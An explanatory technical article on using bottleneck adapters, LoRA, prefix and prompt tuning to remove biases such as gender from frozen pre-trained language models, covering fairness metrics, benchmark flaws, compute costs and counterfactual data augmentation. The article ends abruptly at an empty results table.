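# Adapter tuning: adding or removing a property of a frozen pre-trained model

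## Frozen models, adapters and what it means to remove a property

Adapter tuning changes what a large pre-trained neural network does without changing its weights, the numbers set by training. A developer inserts small new modules, called adapters, between parts of the network and trains only those modules. The fixed network is called the backbone. Engineers first used adapters to fit one model to many tasks without retraining the whole model for each one. Researchers have since used them to give a model a property, such as equal treatment of men and women, or to remove one, such as toxic language or knowledge of a particular book's contents.

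The main alternative is full fine-tuning, which continues training the model and updates all its weights. It takes more compute and can be undone only by restoring a saved copy of the original. It is harder to say whether it also removes properties more thoroughly, partly because "remove" has at least three meanings in this literature.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all of these models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. For example, Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and turns each into a vector of 8,192 numbers (Serret, 2026, *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms*).

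The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two sublayers. The attention sublayer mixes information from the other tokens into each token's vector, weighted by how well they match. In "The surgeon said she was late", the vector for "she" can take in information from "surgeon". The feed-forward sublayer then transforms each vector separately. The encoder of Vaswani and colleagues had six such layers and vectors of 512 numbers.

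Each sublayer adds its result to the vector it received instead of replacing that vector. Engineers call this a skip connection. Leaving aside some rescaling, a layer therefore computes

h_new = h_old + F(h_old)

where F stands for the layer's own computation. The vector that comes out at the top is the original token vector plus the contributions of all the layers, which is why, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, information can persist across many layers. What an early layer writes into the vector stays there unless some later layer cancels it.

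The vector at a given layer is the model's representation of the input at that layer. Its entries are unlabeled, and if they encode the gender of the person in a sentence, they may do so as a combination of hundreds of entries, none of which means "gender" by itself.

A transformer gets its weights in pre-training, a long training run on a very large body of text. Pre-training teaches the model grammar and facts, along with whatever associations the text contains, such as the one between nurses and women. Research on bias often uses BERT, which Google trained to fill in hidden words, and GPT-2, which OpenAI trained to predict the next word. Both are small and old by the standards of 2026, so applying results from them to current models requires some caution.

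### One vector through an adapter

To freeze the backbone is to exclude its weights from any further update. *Adapters*, a paper describing a software library of that name, puts this compactly. If Θ is the set of pre-trained weights, Φ the set of new ones and L the error on a data set D, then *Adapters* (2023) defines training as the search for

Φ* = argmin over Φ of L(D; {Θ, Φ})

Θ appears in the formula because the backbone still does most of the computing. The search runs over Φ alone.

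The classic module is the bottleneck adapter. In the notation of Xie and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models*, it replaces a representation h with

h + f(h W_down) W_up

The matrix W_down shrinks h to a much shorter vector, the non-linear function f transforms that vector, W_up expands the result to the original length, and the adapter adds the expanded vector to h. In their main experiments on gender, Xie and Lukasiewicz shrank BERT's vector from 768 numbers to 16.

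A toy example uses a vector of four numbers and an adapter with a bottleneck of two. Let h = (2, 1, 0, 4), and suppose the backbone encodes gender in the difference between the first two entries, so the same sentence about a woman would give (1, 2, 0, 4).

1. W_down computes two inner numbers: the first entry minus the second, and the second minus the first. For h these are (1, −1).
2. The function f, here the common choice of replacing negative numbers with zero, leaves (1, 0).
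3. W_up turns each unit of the first inner number into (−0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), and each unit of the second into the opposite. The result is (−0.5, 0.5, 0, 0).
4. The adapter adds this to h and passes on (1.5, 1.5, 0, 4).

The woman's vector, (1, 2, 0, 4), also becomes (1.5, 1.5, 0, 4), so everything above the adapter receives identical input for the two sentences. The backbone below the adapter is unchanged and still computes the difference, which anyone can see by reading the vector just before it enters the adapter.

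In practice, training sets these matrices. Both start close to zero, so the adapter adds almost nothing and the model behaves as before, and training then changes them gradually. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, found that training can fail if the adapter starts too far from this neutral state. Other kinds of adapter exist, notably LoRA, which changes a weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices.

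### Where adapters came from

The idea began with images, in *Learning multiple visual domains with residual adapters* (Rebuffi, Bilen and Vedaldi, 2017). They wanted one network to handle ten very different image collections, including aircraft, traffic signs and handwritten characters. Fine-tuning a network on a new collection tends to make it forget the old ones, so they proposed pre-training the main filters on a large collection, then training only small added modules for each new one. Each module computes x + α∗x, where α is a small bank of filters. Setting α to zero returns x unchanged, so the original model can be recovered exactly however the modules are trained.

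Houlsby and colleagues applied the idea to text and added the bottleneck. They had in mind a cloud service whose customers keep bringing new tasks, where full fine-tuning would require storing a new model for each one. They put two adapters in every layer of BERT, one after each sublayer, and trained a few per cent as many weights as full fine-tuning does. The adapted model scored 80.0 on GLUE, a standard set of language tasks, compared with 80.4 for full fine-tuning. Later work used fewer adapters. According to *Adapter-based Approaches to Knowledge-enhanced Language Models* (2024), a single adapter after the feed-forward sublayer performs about as well as the pair.

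Kumar, Lesota and colleagues (2023) make the case for removable modules in fairness work in *Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion*. They argue that ordinary debiasing changes a model irreversibly, although its operators may sometimes want the old behaviour. In a search engine, for example, results for a query on how to become a CEO should not depend on gender, but gender is relevant to a query about early signs of pregnancy. With ordinary debiasing, the operator would have to keep a separate copy of the model for every protected attribute (a characteristic such as gender, race or age that should not influence the output), whereas adapters let the operator keep one backbone and plug modules in or out.

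As well as adding adapters, Houlsby and colleagues retrained each layer's scaling weights and the final classifier for every task. Detaching the adapters therefore restores the original model exactly only if someone also puts back the old scaling weights and classifier.

### Three meanings of removal

Suppose a company uses a language model to screen job applications and wants gender out of it. It might mean any of three things.

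- **The outputs change.** The model invites women and men on equal terms, whatever goes on inside.
- **The representation no longer reveals the attribute.** Nobody can work out an applicant's gender from the vector on which the decision rests.
- **The backbone no longer holds the information.** The weights themselves contain nothing from which gender, or the associations around it, could come back.

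Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) make a similar division in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of methods for making language models forget. They distinguish behavioural suppression, representation-level attenuation and true forgetting, and match each to an opponent. Suppression holds against someone who types ordinary questions. Attenuation makes an attack harder for someone who knows how the model is built. Only true forgetting holds against someone who has the weights, and Shankar and colleagues conclude that none of the families of methods they reviewed achieves it.

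In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for matching a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. They imagine a model trained on mathematical reasoning data that its developer had no right to use. If the model fails the questions in that data set, it appears to have forgotten the data, but it may keep the general skill it gained from them. A retrained model might also still answer some of the questions partly right, so a model that refuses them all departs from the standard, even though its forgetting score looks better.

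Retraining does not guarantee that a property disappears from a model's outputs either. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer could delete every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data and still get a model that draws something very like Spiderman, because models generalise. Removal in the first sense can therefore happen without removal in the third, and vice versa, since a model can still hold something it has stopped producing or produce something whose sources were not in its training data.

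An adapter on a frozen backbone cannot remove a property in the third sense, because training leaves the weights in Θ unchanged and anyone who detaches the adapter has the original model. Kumar and colleagues advertise this reversibility as a feature, but it is a drawback when the aim is removal. How much it matters depends on who can detach the adapter. A company that keeps its model on its own servers and shows customers only the answers may need removal only in the first sense. A company that publishes the weights lets users detach the adapter themselves. In that case full fine-tuning has at least a theoretical advantage, since true removal often requires modifying all the parameters, as *SoK* (2025) observes in a review of unlearning methods. But modifying all of them does not guarantee removal. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning changed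 outputs quickly and representations slowly.

The third meaning may also not make sense for fairness. A book or a person's medical record corresponds to specific pieces of training data, so one can at least describe a model that never saw them, but no list of documents corresponds to gender. Bogen and colleagues note that this kind of removal cannot reach general patterns that a model has learned across its whole training set, and a stereotype is such a pattern. The second meaning is therefore usually the most demanding one available in work on fairness.

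The second meaning requires specifying which representation is meant, as the toy adapter above showed. An adapter in the last layer can remove gender from the vector it outputs while the layers below still encode it. Researchers commonly find that models encode information they never express, and *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) briefly reviews these findings.

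### The measures

The experiments on fairness rely mainly on four measures. Two are based on decisions, one on preferences between sentences and one on representations.

The **stereotype score** is the percentage of examples in a benchmark for which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical version of a text than to the anti-stereotypical one. The ideal is 50%, and a score of 40% is as far from it as 60%. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) describes the two main benchmarks. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, one expressing a stereotype and the other contradicting it, such as a claim that people in trailers are alcoholics and the same claim about people in mansions. StereoSet gives a sentence with a gap and three fillings: one stereotypical, one anti-stereotypical and one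 that makes no sense.

The **demographic parity gap** is the difference between groups in how often they get the favourable decision. If 100 women and 100 men apply for a job and the model invites 30 of the women and 45 of the men, the gap is 15 percentage points. Deleting the gender field from the applications does not reliably close the gap, because other attributes often correlate with the protected one, as *Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework* (2019) notes.

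The **equal opportunity gap** makes the same comparison only among the people who deserve the favourable decision. Suppose 50 of the women and 50 of the men are qualified, and the model invited only qualified people. It then invited 30 of the 50 qualified women (60%) and 45 of the 50 qualified men (90%), a gap of 30 points.

If the company tries to fix its model by having it invite 15 more women, all of them unqualified, the model invites 45 women and 45 men, and the demographic parity gap is zero. The equal opportunity gap is still 30 points, because the model still doesn't invite the 20 qualified women it overlooked before.

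**Leakage** is how well a new classifier, called a probe, can learn to predict the protected attribute from the model's vector representations. Kumar and colleagues report it as balanced accuracy, which is the probe's accuracy within each group, averaged over the groups. This keeps a probe from scoring well by always guessing the largest group. If 90 of 100 texts are by men, a probe that always answers "man" is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is the average of 100% and 0%, or 50%, which is chance. With five groups, chance is 20%. One of their data sets has two gender labels and five age groups, so a leakage of 52% would mean nearly perfect concealment of gender but a serious failure to conceal age.

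If the vectors of women and men have exactly the same distribution, then so do the outputs of any classifier that uses only those vectors, and the demographic parity gap is zero. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) proves a version of this. A zero gap does not rule out leakage, since a model that invites everybody has no gap whatever its vectors reveal. To guarantee equal opportunity, the vectors must be uninformative about gender among qualified applicants alone, which a probe trained on everyone does not check.

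Any low leakage figure depends on both the probe and the data. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) warns that someone with a more powerful model than the one used to hide an attribute may recover it. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) shows that no representation designed in advance can guarantee demographic parity on a population whose distribution the designer has not seen. Measured leakage near chance is useful evidence that one kind of probe failed on one data set, but it is far from proof that the information is gone.

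### Trouble with the stereotype benchmarks

The stereotype score has worse problems. The ideal score is 50%, but a model that assigns probabilities at random also scores 50%, so debiasing that simply damages a model can look like success. Meade and colleagues tested five debiasing techniques and found that better scores often came with worse language modelling, which made it difficult to tell whether the debiasing had worked. StereoSet partly guards against this with a second score, which measures how often the model ranks a meaningful filling above a nonsensical one. A random model does badly on that score. A 50% average can also hide strong stereotypes on some topics when strong anti-stereotypes on others cancel them out.

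The benchmarks are also small. The gender part of CrowS-Pairs has 262 examples and the religion part has 105. If the 262 are treated as a random sample, a model with no preference would score between about 44% and 56% in 95% of cases. The original BERT scores 57.25%. Scores also vary between training runs. When Xie and Lukasiewicz debiased BERT by full fine-tuning under five random seeds, the average score fell to 56.11%, with a standard deviation of 2.15 points, nearly twice the size of the improvement.

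The benchmarks also give conflicting results. In the same experiments, the same BERT adapter scored 51.68% on CrowS-Pairs, close to ideal, and 56.04% on StereoSet, where BERT had started from 60.28%. The conflict was sharper when Meade and colleagues applied SentenceDebias to GPT-2. This technique estimates the directions in which representations differ by gender and subtracts them. The StereoSet score improved from 62.65% to 56.05%. But on SEAT, which tests how close the vectors of gendered words are to those of words for career or family, the average effect size rose from 0.113 to 0.251, where zero is ideal. Meade and colleagues doubt SEAT because it had detected no significant bias in GPT-2 to begin with, so the rise may not mean that the technique made the representations worse.

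Papers that use the same benchmark may calculate its score differently, so their figures may not be comparable. The original CrowS-Pairs metric scores the words that the two sentences in a pair share. Meade and colleagues instead scored the words that differ, because of concerns about calibration.

Finally, the benchmarks test for American stereotypes. CrowS-Pairs covers historically disadvantaged groups in the United States. Yogarajan, Dobbie and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Bias in Pre-trained Language Models*, find that bias research in general is skewed towards the US and similarly resource-rich countries, and towards binary gender. Writing from New Zealand, they argue that nobody can simply apply such tools unchanged to protect Māori. A model with a perfect score on either benchmark could still have many prejudices that the American test sentences don't cover.

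## Choosing the module and counting its cost

After deciding which property to change and how to measure it, a developer chooses a module to attach to the frozen model. Four kinds are in common use, and they differ in where they act, how many weights they add and whether they slow down the finished model. In their usual settings, all four train a tiny share of the weights, but they reduce memory and time by much less than they reduce the number of trained weights.

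### Where each module acts

The bottleneck adapter sits between sublayers and corrects the vector that passes through it. LoRA acts inside a sublayer, on one of its weight matrices. Where the original model computes W₀x, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, compute

h = W₀x + (α/r) BAx

W₀ is the frozen matrix, with d rows and k columns. A has r rows and k columns, so it shrinks the input to r numbers, and B has d rows and r columns, so it expands those to d numbers. The number r is the rank, and α is a constant that sets the strength of the change. Unlike the bottleneck adapter, LoRA has no non-linear function between its two matrices.

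Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the product BA is zero and the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original. If A were zero too, neither matrix would ever change, because the correction to each is proportional to the other. Dividing by r keeps the early changes about the same size whatever the rank. *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) reports that the learning curves for different ranks were so alike at first that the experimenters worried a bug was making the program ignore the rank.

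A rank of 1 is enough for the toy example in the previous section, where the man's vector was (2, 1, 0, 4) and the woman's was (1, 2, 0, 4). Suppose W₀ passes vectors through unchanged and α/r is 1. Let A be the row (1, −1, 0, 0) and B the column (−0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). For the man, Ax is 1, so the correction is (−0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and the result is (1.5, 1.5, 0, 4). For the woman, Ax is −1, so the correction is (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0) and the result is also (1.5, 1.5, 0, 4). The bottleneck adapter needed two inner numbers because its non-linear function discards negative values.

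Prefix tuning works on attention, which compares one token's "query" vector with another's "key" vector and then mixes in a third vector, the "value". *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) adds a few trainable keys and values in every layer, as if invisible words stood in front of the text. Training these vectors directly proved unstable, so Li and Liang trained a separate network to produce them and discarded it afterwards. The stored prefix therefore has fewer parameters than they trained.

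Prompt tuning adds trainable vectors only in front of the input, and the frozen layers process them like any other tokens. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) used it on T5, a family of Google language models, in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*. For the largest model, with 11 billion weights, a prompt of five vectors has only 20,480 numbers. Prompt tuning matched full fine-tuning at that size but fell behind on smaller models. According to *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), it catches up at about 10 billion weights. BERT has 110 million, so it is a hard test for prompt tuning.

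### Merging and delay

LoRA is the only one of the four that a developer can merge into the backbone. Since W₀ and BA have the same shape, the developer can add them once and store the sum. In the toy example, the first two rows of the merged matrix are both (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), so a single multiplication averages the two entries. The merged model runs exactly as fast as the original. To switch to another adapter, the developer subtracts BA and adds the new adapter's product.

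Merging also affects who can undo the change. If a company publishes only the merged weights, users cannot remove the adapter unless they have A and B or a copy of W₀. If the backbone is already public, they can download W₀.

A bottleneck adapter cannot merge in this way, because no fixed matrix reproduces its non-linear function. Hu and colleagues measured the resulting delay on GPT-2 medium, with 11 million weights in the adapters. Processing 16 texts of 256 tokens at once took 338 milliseconds without adapters, 355 with one adapter per layer and 366 with two, a delay of 5% to 8%. Processing a single text of 128 tokens took 19.8 milliseconds without adapters, 23.9 with one per layer and 25.8 with two, a delay of 21% to 30%. Graphics processors (GPUs) are fast because they do many calculations at the same time, but an adapter cannot start until the sublayer before it has finished. With one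 short text, the GPU has little other work to do in the meantime.

Xie and Lukasiewicz list "nearly no additional computation" in use as an advantage of these modules. The modules do add little arithmetic, but they may still cause a noticeable delay in a service that answers one user at a time.

Prefixes and prompts cannot be merged into the model's weights either. Both lengthen the sequence that attention processes, and a prompt also takes up room in the input. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so the longest prompt Xie and Lukasiewicz tried for religious bias, at 384 vectors, leaves 128 positions for the text.

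### Counting the weights

These experiments use BERT-base, which has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. With a bottleneck of 16, each layer's adapter has 2 × 768 × 16 = 24,576 weights in its two matrices, plus 784 biases, which are constants added to the 16 inner numbers and the 768 outputs. That makes 25,360 per layer and 304,320 in all, or 0.28% of BERT's 109.5 million weights. The real count is slightly higher because Xie and Lukasiewicz's design adds a normalisation step.

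A 768 × 768 attention matrix has 589,824 weights. At rank 8, LoRA's matrices A and B together have 2 × 768 × 8 = 12,288 weights, one forty-eighth as many. Adapting the query and value matrices in all 12 layers requires 24 such pairs.

| Module | Where it acts | Trainable weights on BERT-base | Merges into the backbone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck adapter, width 16 | After the feed-forward sublayer, in every layer | 304,320 | No |
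| LoRA, rank 8 | Inside the query and value matrices, in every layer | 294,912 | Yes |
| Prefix tuning, 16 vectors | Keys and values, in every layer | 294,912 | No |
| Prompt tuning, 16 vectors | Input only | 12,288 | No |

A prompt would need 384 vectors to match the prefix's count, so Xie and Lukasiewicz compared the two at equal length instead.

These small percentages depend on the settings. Xie and Lukasiewicz found the sizes in the table too small for race and religion and tried bottlenecks of up to 384. At that width the adapters have 7.1 million weights, or 6.5% of BERT. According to Thinking Machines Lab, LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million weights at rank 1 but 700 million at rank 256 on every matrix, almost 9% of the model.

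The placement of the added weights matters as well as their number. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, and many later papers did the same. Thinking Machines Lab compared 0.25 billion LoRA weights on the attention matrices with 0.24 billion on the feed-forward matrices, and the feed-forward version learned clearly better. Adapting the attention matrices as well brought no further gain. These were general training tasks, so the result may not apply to removing a property.

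Some adapter systems are large. DAM, Kumar and colleagues' system that combines a task adapter with removable debiasing adapters, trains 24.8 million weights on BERT-base, 23% as many as full fine-tuning (110.1 million). On the much smaller BERT-Mini, it trains 11% as many.

Two design choices explain most of this. The task adapter alone has 14.8 million weights, exactly what 12 adapters with an inner width of 768 would have, plus a classifier, so this "bottleneck" does not narrow the vector. DAM also needs a fusion layer, an attention step that mixes the adapters' outputs. If that step uses full 768 × 768 matrices for its queries, keys and values, it has 21.2 million weights over 12 layers, which would leave too little of the 24.8 million for the adapters. Kumar and colleagues freeze the adapters before they train the fusion layer, so the published figure may cover only the final stage,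 and the complete set of added modules may be larger.

### Why memory and time fall so much less

When Xie and Lukasiewicz debiased BERT by full fine-tuning, training used about 19 GB of memory and took about 6 hours. Training only the small modules used 12 to 17 GB and took 4 to 5 hours. This updated less than 0.3% of the weights but still needed at least 60% of the memory and two thirds of the time. On GPT-2, memory use fell only from 18 GB to 15 or 16 GB, and training time from 7 hours to 5.

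Part of the memory holds the model itself. For each weight it trains, the software stores the weight, its gradient (the direction and size of the correction it needs) and running averages of past gradients. In a common set-up, this takes 16 bytes per trained weight, compared with 2 for a frozen weight (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2025, *LoRAFusion*). Freezing can therefore shrink this part of the memory at most eightfold, however few weights the adapter has, because the backbone must still be in memory.

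In a model as small as BERT, this part takes only about 1.8 GB of the 19, at 16 bytes per weight. Most of the rest is activations, the intermediate results a model computes between input and output. Training needs them to work backwards through the network and find out how each weight contributed to the error. *Your representations are in the network* (2023) explains that once any layer needs a gradient, memory must hold the activations of everything after it. LoRA and similar methods usually train something in the first layers, so they store activations for nearly the whole network. *FedQuad* (2025) found that activations took up most of the memory when training RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, with LoRA.

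Freezing does save some of the memory used for activations. Passing the error back through a frozen matrix with no adapter requires the matrix but not its input, so the software can discard that input. This is probably why Xie and Lukasiewicz saved up to 7 GB, even though the weights, gradients and running averages came to less than 2 GB.

The limit on time is easier to derive. Thinking Machines Lab counts the multiplications for a matrix of N × N weights and one input vector. Full fine-tuning does three rounds of N²:

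1. It multiplies the input by the matrix.
2. It passes the error back through the matrix to the layer below.
3. It works out the correction to each weight in the matrix.

Freezing the matrix removes only the third round, since adapters lower down need the error signal and the first two must still happen. LoRA at rank R adds 6NR multiplications, so the total is 2N² + 6NR, compared with 3N² without freezing. For BERT's 768 × 768 matrix and rank 8, that is 1.22 million compared with 1.77 million, or 69%, and a smaller adapter cannot bring this below two thirds.

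Several measurements agree with this. *FedQuad* reports that LoRA cut the time per batch on RoBERTa-large from 1,002 to 699 milliseconds, or 70% of the original. Li and Liang needed 0.2 hours per pass through their data to train a prefix and 0.3 for full fine-tuning. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000, but each token still took 75% as long, with speed rising from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens per second on each GPU.

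LoRA is sometimes slower than full fine-tuning. In *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think*, Ko (2025) timed three models of 0.3 to 1.5 billion weights on one GPU, with four texts at a time. The forward and backward passes together took 11% to 47% longer with LoRA. Zhu and colleagues found a likely cause by profiling a single layer. LoRA's small multiplications do little arithmetic, but they and the steps around them repeatedly move large activations in and out of memory. The frozen matrix's two rounds took only about 60% of the layer's running time, so the whole layer took as long as about 3.3 rounds, compared with three for full fine-tuning.

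Both measurements leave out the final step, where full fine-tuning updates every weight and LoRA updates only a few. Ko's models and batches were also small, so the overhead took up a larger share of the time. Zhu and colleagues wrote new code that merges several of the memory-heavy steps, and it ran 1.27 times as fast on average. The extra time therefore comes largely from the software, and a developer who needs fast training should time both methods before assuming that LoRA will be faster.

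### Measured costs on large models

Even with the eightfold limit, LoRA saves a lot of memory on large models, because the weights take up so much of it. For Llama-3.1-70B, Zhu and colleagues put the weights, gradients and running averages at about 1,120 GB for full fine-tuning and 142 GB for LoRA at rank 16. Full fine-tuning therefore needs at least 14 GPUs with 80 GB each, and LoRA needs at least two, before counting activations.

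Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis*, trained LoRA modules to even out a model's diagnostic accuracy across ethnic groups. The modules had about 20 million weights, 0.24% of the backbone's 8.3 billion, and each method took about 2.5 hours to train on 7,000 images. The researchers did not run full fine-tuning for comparison. At 16 bytes per weight, it would have needed about 133 GB of memory before activations.

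More elaborate versions of LoRA can lose much of its saving in memory and time. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) trained several on Llama-3.1-8B with a single GPU. Plain LoRA took 4 hours 42 minutes and used 30 GB. DoRA, which treats the size and direction of the weights separately, used 53 GB. LoRAMoE, which routes each input among several LoRA modules, took 36 and a half hours, nearly eight times as long as plain LoRA. This longer training time is relevant to anyone planning a separate module for each protected attribute, although other ways of combining modules may need less compute.

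On small hardware, the main constraint is whether the job fits in memory. *Accuracy and Efficiency Trade-Offs in LLM-Based Malware Detection and Explanation* (2025) used a consumer GPU with 8 GB of memory. Training with LoRA took 59 minutes at rank 16, 73 at rank 256 and 145 at rank 512, compared with 384 for full fine-tuning. The highest-rank LoRA took almost as long as full fine-tuning. It no longer fitted in memory with ordinary settings, so the software had to discard activations and recompute them.

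With several large GPUs, LoRA can use more memory than full fine-tuning. *Focusing on What Matters* (2025) reports results for OpenVLA, a model that controls robots, trained on eight GPUs. Full fine-tuning used an average of 58 GiB per GPU and LoRA used 68 GiB, even though LoRA processed half as many examples at a time. The full fine-tuning set-up spread its memory more evenly across the GPUs. LoRA was still faster, at 225 examples per second against 157.

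These figures are for a single training run, but finding good settings takes many runs. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA works best with a learning rate (the size of each training step) about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so settings do not carry over directly. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Beware of the Batch Size*, found that changing only the number of examples per step could shift LoRA's accuracy by more than ten points. They trained 135 models to map this effect for one method, which took about 1,058 GPU-hours. To use less compute, they suggest tuning on a smaller model at a lower rank, as long as the data set stays the same size. When a paper reports that one kind of adapter beats another, the difference may come from the settings.

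### Storing many tasks and many properties

The storage needed for each new version shrinks in proportion to the number of trained parameters, because a developer keeps only the trained weights. Hu and colleagues stored an adapted version of GPT-3 in 35 MB, whereas a full copy takes 350 GB. A hundred adapted versions need about 354 GB including the shared backbone, compared with 35 TB for a hundred separate models.

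The gap grows when each task needs a version for every combination of properties. Suppose a company uses BERT for ten tasks and wants to switch the influence of gender, race and age on or off separately. Each task then needs 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, so full fine-tuning produces 80 models of 438 MB each, or 35 GB in total. With modules, the company keeps one backbone, ten task adapters and three debiasing adapters. Each adapter takes 1.2 MB with a bottleneck of 16, so the total is about 454 MB.

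That sum assumes that any debiasing adapter works with any task adapter and with the other debiasing adapters, which may not be true. DAM trains a fusion layer to make them work together. At 24.8 million weights per task, ten tasks would add about 1 GB, plus any adapters that the figure leaves out, which is still far less than 35 GB. But a company that needs one task with one property removed, and never wants the original back, saves no storage by using an adapter. Full fine-tuning would leave it with one model, while an unmerged adapter would require a small extra file as well.

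The same arithmetic applies to sending weights over a network. In federated training, many devices train on their own data and share only the updates. *FedQuad* reports that LoRA cut what each device sends per round from 1,355 MB to 6 MB.

A server has to leave stored modules unmerged to use them on demand. As Hu and colleagues acknowledge, requests for different adapters are difficult to process in one batch after merging, because each merged model has its own weights. *S-LoRA* (2023) describes a system that serves thousands of LoRA adapters from one backbone, and according to Thinking Machines Lab, widely used serving software now does the same. Among the lightweight methods of early 2021, Li and Liang had presented only prefixes as allowing such mixed batches. A search engine could therefore apply a gender adapter to some queries and leave it off others in the same batch. But an unmerged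 LoRA adds work to every request that uses it, so the search engine would lose LoRA's main advantage over the other modules.

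## Training an adapter on counterfactual text

The simplest way to train an adapter for fairness is to change the training text and keep the same training objective. In this method, called counterfactual data augmentation, the developer adds copies of ordinary text in which words for one group replace words for another, then trains the adapter to predict words in both the originals and the copies. The method also works with full fine-tuning, so researchers can compare adapters with full fine-tuning on the same text.

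### Building the text

The developer starts with a list of word pairs. For gender, Xie and Lukasiewicz used more than fifty pairs, including "he"/"she" and "spokesman"/"spokeswoman". A program replaces every listed word in each sentence with its counterpart, so "He thanked his wife" becomes "She thanked her husband". It also keeps the original sentence.

Even the gender list causes problems. "Her" can become either "him" or "his", and the list alone doesn't determine which. "Chick" is paired with "dude", so swapping it in a sentence about hens would be a mistake. Some correct swaps also produce text that hardly anyone would write, such as a sentence about a man giving birth to twins.

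With three groups the swapping itself can go wrong. Take the sentence "The rabbi invited the priest to the synagogue". A program that replaced each word at random might turn the rabbi into an imam but the synagogue into a church. It might also turn both men into imams, which would merge two groups into one. Xie and Lukasiewicz avoid both errors by reassigning whole groups:

1. The program finds the groups in the sentence, here Jewish and Christian.
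2. It lists every way to put two different groups, out of the three, in those two places. There are 3 × 2 = 6 ways, one of which is the original.
3. It draws two of the other five at random.
4. For each draw, it replaces all the words of a group together.

Replacing Jewish terms with Muslim ones and Christian terms with Jewish ones gives "The imam invited the rabbi to the mosque". A sentence that mentions only one group has two alternatives, and the program uses both.

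### What one sentence teaches

Suppose the collection contains "He is a doctor" and its swapped copy "She is a doctor", and training hides the first word of each from BERT. BERT must predict the same probabilities for the hidden word in both, since the visible words are the same. Say these are 80% for "he" and 20% for "she".

The penalty for each guess is −ln(p), where p is the probability of the correct word. That is 0.22 for the original and 1.61 for the copy, an average of 0.92. If BERT gave each word 50%, the average would be 0.69, the lowest possible. Training therefore adjusts the adapter to move BERT's guess towards an even split.

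With GPT-2, which predicts the next word, the adapter learns from the same pair in the other direction, from pronoun to profession. "Doctor" now follows "He is a" and "She is a" equally often in the training text, so the adapter learns to give it the same probability after both.

This training rewards the adapter for keeping gender in the representation, because the model still needs that information to continue "She hurt" with "herself" and "He hurt" with "himself". Training on counterfactual text therefore targets the model's outputs, and there is no reason to expect a probe for gender to fail afterwards.

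### ADELE

Lauscher, Lüken and Glavaš (2021), in *Sustainable Modular Debiasing of Language Models*, combined this training with bottleneck adapters and named the method ADELE. They took a third of the text of English Wikipedia and BookCorpus, a collection of books, and swapped 193 pairs of gendered words. The resulting corpus had 105,306,803 sentences. Their adapters for BERT had an inner width of 48 and 884,736 weights in total. They trained the adapters on the original sentences first, then on the swapped ones.

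They ran three tests on the language model itself (intrinsic tests) and two after further training for a task (extrinsic tests).

| Test | What it measures | Ideal | BERT | BERT with ADELE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEC-Pro | How much more a profession raises the probability of a male word than of a female one | 0 | 1.33 | 0.39 |
| DisCo | Overlap between the likely completions for a male and a female name | 1 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
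| WEAT | Whether male words lie closer to science, and female words to art | 0 | 0.79 | −0.98 |
| Bias-STS-B (extrinsic) | Difference between "man" and "woman" when the model rates how similar two sentences are | 0 | 0.313 | 0.121 |
| Bias-NLI (extrinsic) | Share of cases in which the model rightly draws no conclusion from gender | 100% | 1.0% | 12.7% |

Four of the five results improved, with little loss in task performance. Accuracy on the inference task behind Bias-NLI fell from 84.8% to 84.1%. On WEAT, however, the adapter turned a statistically insignificant effect into a larger one in the opposite direction.

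The twelvefold improvement on Bias-NLI is also less impressive than it sounds, because the debiased model still got 87% of the items wrong. In one example, the model must decide whether "A woman bought a car" implies or contradicts "A physician bought a car", and the correct answer is neither.

Lauscher and colleagues compared ADELE with a BERT model trained from scratch on swapped text. ADELE did better on BEC-Pro (0.39 against 1.11) and worse on Bias-STS-B (0.121 against 0.087). The BERT model was three times as large, so the comparison can't isolate the adapter's effect.

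They also attached an adapter to multilingual BERT and trained it on English text only. The BEC-Pro score fell from 0.81 to 0.30 in English and from 1.10 to 0.67 in German. WEAT gave mixed results in six other languages. With all layers averaged, the effect went from 1.02 to −0.25 in Italian, but only from 1.49 to 1.24 in Russian. So some of the correction carries over between languages, probably because multilingual BERT represents gender in partly the same way in each.

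### Why race and religion went worse

Xie and Lukasiewicz tested adapters and full fine-tuning on the same swapped text, a random fifth of their augmented Wikipedia. They ran each method five times. These are the average stereotype scores, where 50 is ideal:

| Model and bias | CrowS-Pairs: original | Full fine-tuning | Adapter | StereoSet: original | Full fine-tuning | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
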